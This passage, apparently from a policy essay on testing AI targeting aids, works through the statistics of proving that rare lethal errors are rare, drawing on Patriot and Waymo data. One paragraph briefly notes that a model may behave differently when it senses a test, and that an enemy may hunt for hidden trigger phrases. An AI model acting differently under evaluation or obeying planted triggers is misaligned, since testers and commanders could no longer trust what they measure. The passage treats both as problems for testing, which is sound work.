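For tasks with a right answer, this reply is largely convincing. It can also lead to better decisions than choosing between the old system and the new. Suppose a model misidentifies 1 per cent of vehicles in open country and 6 per cent in cities, while analysts misidentify 2 and 3 per cent. If one vehicle in ten is in a city, the model's average error rate is 1.5 per cent and the analysts' is 2.1. Using the model in open country and the analysts in cities would lower the rate to 1.2 per cent. However, the worst condition may be one that nobody tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that if developers keep adjusting a model to do well in European trials, it can get worse elsewhere, even in places its training data covered.

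A more detailed comparison often gives a mixed result, so somebody has to weigh one kind of failure against another. In the example with 100 crews, the shared model makes fewer errors on average, but its worst case is worse than the crews'. The army should choose the model if it considers 100 simultaneous errors less bad than 200 separate ones, and keep the crews if it considers them worse. For example, if it counts them as 300, the model's weighted error count is 3 per vehicle type against the crews' 2. An experiment can't determine that weight, because it depends on what losses the army and its government can bear.

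Two of the failures are also hard to capture in any trial. If a model behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, testers may be measuring the wrong behaviour. They can reduce this problem by making the trial look like ordinary work, roughly as Chupilkin recommends. Hidden orders are harder to test for, because the enemy keeps looking for a phrase that works even after the trial has ended. The test report can include only the worst case the testers found, and an opponent with the same model and more time may find a worse one.

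For summaries and plans, a richer comparison can measure things that have right answers, such as invented facts, missing facts from an agreed list, and breaches of a legal checklist. It cannot measure which summary or plan was better overall. An army could therefore give the model work whose results it can check. For example, the model might search forty reports for every mention of a school, which testers can score exactly, while an analyst still writes the summary.

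## Can testing show that a rare lethal error is rare enough?

Testers can score a label such as "launcher" exactly, but some lethal errors are too rare to show up in an ordinary trial. In Iraq, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Anyone trying to show that a new system is safer has to know how many accident-free trials are enough.

### The rule of three

A trial here means any occasion on which the system could make the lethal error, such as a friendly aircraft flying past a battery. If the chance of the error is *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95 per cent upper bound, which solves:

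(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p is about 3, and:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, testers who see no errors in n trials can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, they can claim that the rate is below 1 in 100, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 20,500, they need about 61,400 trials without an error.

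One error raises the requirement to about 97,000 trials, and two raise it to about 129,000. Even a good system can easily fail the test. One that errs half as often as Patriot did has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 61,400 trials without an error, and one that errs a tenth as often will still fail about one time in four.

The figure of 61,400 is also calculated as if Patriot's rate were known exactly, although that rate comes from only two accidents. If the new system and Patriot were equally dangerous, the chance that both accidents would fall among Patriot's 41,000 sorties rather than the new system's *n* sorties would be (41,000 ÷ (41,000 + n))². That chance drops to 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 142,000.

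Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a clean record implies about the future. They derived a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion of the software. In terms of trials instead of hours, it is roughly:

chance of no error in the next m trials = n ÷ (n + m)

After 61,400 trials without a lethal error, the chance of completing another 61,400 without one is only 50 per cent. If the system were then used in a campaign of 13,000 targets, like the one against Iran, the chance of at least one lethal error would be about 17 per cent.

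### Comparing two error rates

Common errors are much easier to study. Testers who compare two systems normally accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level). They also want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (the power). If each system gets its own set of independent cases, the number of trials is:

n per system = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

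Here p₁ and p₂ are the two systems' error rates (or accuracy rates), and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

Suppose analysts identify 84 per cent of objects correctly, as the 18th Airborne Corps' analysts did, and a new aid identifies 88 per cent. The formula gives a sample size of 7.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,180 objects each for the analysts and the aid. For error rates of 2 and 1 per cent, it gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,310 objects each.

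| Existing system | New aid | Trials needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 84% accurate | 60% accurate | about 50 |
| 84% accurate | 88% accurate | about 1,180 |
| Wrong 2% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time | about 2,310 |
| Lethal error once in 20,500 | Lethal error once in 41,000 | about 964,000 |

The Army could have shown the 2024 gap between Maven and its analysts by testing each on about 50 objects. Showing that a new system causes half as many accidents as Patriot would take nearly a million trials of each system.

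Horowitz asks only that a new system be as good as the old one. No trial can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so testers have to choose a margin, the largest deterioration they would accept. If both systems are wrong 2 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,420 trials of each to show that the new one is less than 1 percentage point worse, at the same power and with 5 per cent significance in a one-sided test. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials. With a 1-point margin for lethal errors, an army would be accepting up to 10 extra deaths or wrong strikes per 1,000 trials, so a margin wide enough to make the trial practical may be far too wide for lethal errors.

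### Why the real burden is heavier

Both formulas assume independent trials and a constant error rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of methods for testing driverless cars, warns that these assumptions may fail when the software or the surroundings change. The assumptions are even less likely to hold in war.

Suppose the 61,400 trials are vehicles in 3,070 satellite images, with 20 in each. Vehicles in one image share light, haze and camera angle. If the aid tends to get a whole image right or wrong, the test contains only 3,070 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20,500.

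The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose an aid makes a lethal error once in 100,000 vehicles in open country and once in 1,000 in cities, and 1 per cent of the test vehicles are in cities. The aid would have a 29 per cent chance of getting through all 61,400 trials without a lethal error. If half the vehicles in the next war were in cities, it would make a lethal error about once in 2,000 vehicles, ten times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

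An enemy can change the mix of cases on purpose, for instance by jamming IFF, as in the 1988 Patriot exercise. Sixty thousand trials without jamming would not have shown how badly the crews did when IFF was jammed. Testers can add jamming and decoys, but the enemy will look for something the tests left out.

Software engineers had similar arguments long before military AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. The paper makes an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time.

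Testing a targeting aid for a rare lethal error is expensive but possible. A rate of 1 in 20,500 is modest by aviation standards, and software that takes a tenth of a second per image could process 61,400 images in under two hours. The difficulty is finding out what was really in them, which at ten minutes per object would take one investigator about five years of full-time work. This fits the argument Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, made in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), that engineers can put a number on software reliability in some useful cases, though probably not in all.

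Testers can multiply two programs' error rates to find how often both will be wrong only if the programs err independently. If each errs once in 143 trials and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 20,500 trials, and by the rule of three, testers could check each program with about 430 clean trials. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. With a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors, the two programs would both be wrong about once in 1,300 trials. Multiplying the aid's error rate by the share of errors that officers usually miss also assumes independence. In either case, testers have to measure how often the two fail together, which again takes 61,400 trials.

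Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem either. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a military-style command-and-control program. By the 40th failure, testers had run the program for 22 times its estimated average time between failures, and by the 130th, for 70 times.

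### What driverless cars showed

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing the improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

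By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. Waymo still has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock were therefore right about deaths, but serious injuries are more common, and the difference was large enough to be detected much sooner.

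The company compiled those figures itself, but an independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million miles, there were 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

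This is encouraging for the comparative standard, but most of the evidence came after the cars were carrying the public. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that showing a fleet has been safe is different from showing in advance that a new design will be. An army that fielded a targeting aid to collect equivalent data would risk bombing people by mistake in the process.

Waymo's method suggests that testers could usefully count wrong nominations, including those officers catch, instead of deaths, because wrong nominations are far more common than wrong strikes. This works only if wrong nominations and wrong strikes rise and fall together. Serious injuries probably predict road deaths fairly well, but wrong nominations could fall without reducing wrong strikes if the remaining mistakes are the ones officers miss.

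### Trials that allow a comparison

The most promising remedy is a silent trial, in which the aid runs alongside the analysts but they don't see its output. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar when they work out what a car would have done if its safety driver hadn't taken over.

A silent trial needs fewer cases because the analysts and the aid examine the same ones. Suppose again that analysts are wrong 2 per cent of the time and the aid 1 per cent, and that the analysts also make half of the aid's errors. About 1,570 vehicles are enough for the whole comparison, instead of 2,310 for the analysts and another 2,310 for the aid. If the only labels are "launcher" and "not a launcher", two matching answers must be both right or both wrong, so they don't affect the difference between the error rates. Investigators need to establish the truth only for the vehicles where the answers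 differ, about 31 in this example.

The silent trial is therefore an easy way to gather evidence for a comparative claim about ordinary errors. It provides poor evidence for a bounded claim, meaning a claim that an error rate is below a stated limit in stated conditions, because checking the 31 disputed vehicles cannot uncover mistakes that both sides made. To find those, investigators would also have to check a large sample of the vehicles on which the two sides agreed. They would still need to follow with a trial using real officers and planted errors, because a silent aid does not influence anyone.

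Simulation can support a comparison with existing staff too, if they work through the same scenes, as crews did in the Air Force's planning trials. It can also produce rare situations on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

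A million simulated flights without an accident give an upper bound of about 1 in 330,000 on the accident rate, but only for the conditions the designers put into the simulator. If nobody had thought of ghost tracks, a simulated Patriot would never have fired at one. Simulation is much better at rejecting a bad system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving program in simulation and on a track. It had only 6 of the 14 skills they looked for, and it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so rejecting it does not take 275 million miles of testing.

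Staged release means giving the aid to a few units first and to more only if the results are good. The army can then compare ordinary errors with and without the aid, if it chooses the first units at random and investigates strikes equally hard everywhere. Large differences show up quickly. According to Waymo, 5.4 million miles in Atlanta were enough to show a reduction in crashes, including 86 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

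For rare lethal errors, a staged release can only tighten the upper bound on the error rate, but it limits the damage while it does so. Littlewood and Strigini's formula can help an army decide how fast to expand the aid's use. After 3,000 strikes without a lethal error, the chance of another 3,000 without one is even, while the chance of another 300 without one is 91 per cent. An army that doubled the cumulative number of strikes at each stage would therefore have only an even chance of completing each stage without a lethal error.

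### Measures that support only a limit

Limits on use make a bounded claim easier to test because the claim covers fewer conditions. If the aid may nominate vehicles in open country but never in cities, testers can run all 61,400 trials in open country. Waymo has such a limit in practice, since its cities get hardly any snow and its safety record therefore includes almost no driving in snow. Maven did badly in snow, so an army would want a similar limit on using it there. But a limit doesn't show how the aid compares with analysts in the conditions where it is allowed, and commanders may drop the limit when the fighting moves to a city.

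Monitoring after fielding can catch changes that no earlier trial could include. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that models that advise commanders may drift in ways operators cannot detect. The value of monitoring depends on what share of errors investigators find. If they find only a quarter of wrong strikes, a record of 61,400 strikes with no known errors puts an upper bound of only about 1 in 5,100 on the rate of wrong strikes. This record can be compared with the old system's only if investigators searched equally hard for the old system's mistakes. Even on American roads, IIHS considers the reporting system too weak for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet.

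Any software update can weaken the evidence from all these methods. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Waymo combines the miles from many software versions because splitting them would leave too little data on each, so its record describes a series of programs. Waymo separately checks each new version against acceptance criteria. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objects that calculations of how many miles are enough assume that updates never create a defect.

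A supplier's good history is only weak support for a claim about an error that occurs once in 20,500 trials. If eight releases in a row have met the standard, an observer with no other information should give the ninth a 90 per cent chance of meeting it, according to another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas.

A retest rule would set out which tests the army must repeat and when. If the army has kept 61,400 labelled images, it can run a new model on all of them in hours. If the new model makes no lethal errors, the upper bound on its lethal error rate is the same as the old model's, provided its developers have never seen the images. The army would have to keep the images secret and regularly replace some with new ones from the current war. Officers would also have to repeat the trial with planted errors, since they may be worse at catching the new model's mistakes. A new region, a new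 enemy tactic or a lower score threshold could also trigger a retest. Retesting would keep the upper bound up to date, but the bound alone wouldn't show how the model's error rate compares with that of the system it is meant to replace.

The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves time for some of this testing. At the pace of the Iran campaign, about 340 targets a day, a silent trial would collect 1,570 cases in five days, assuming the cases were independent and investigators could keep up. Collecting 61,400 real targets would take six months, and the Pentagon could have replaced the model five or six times by then.
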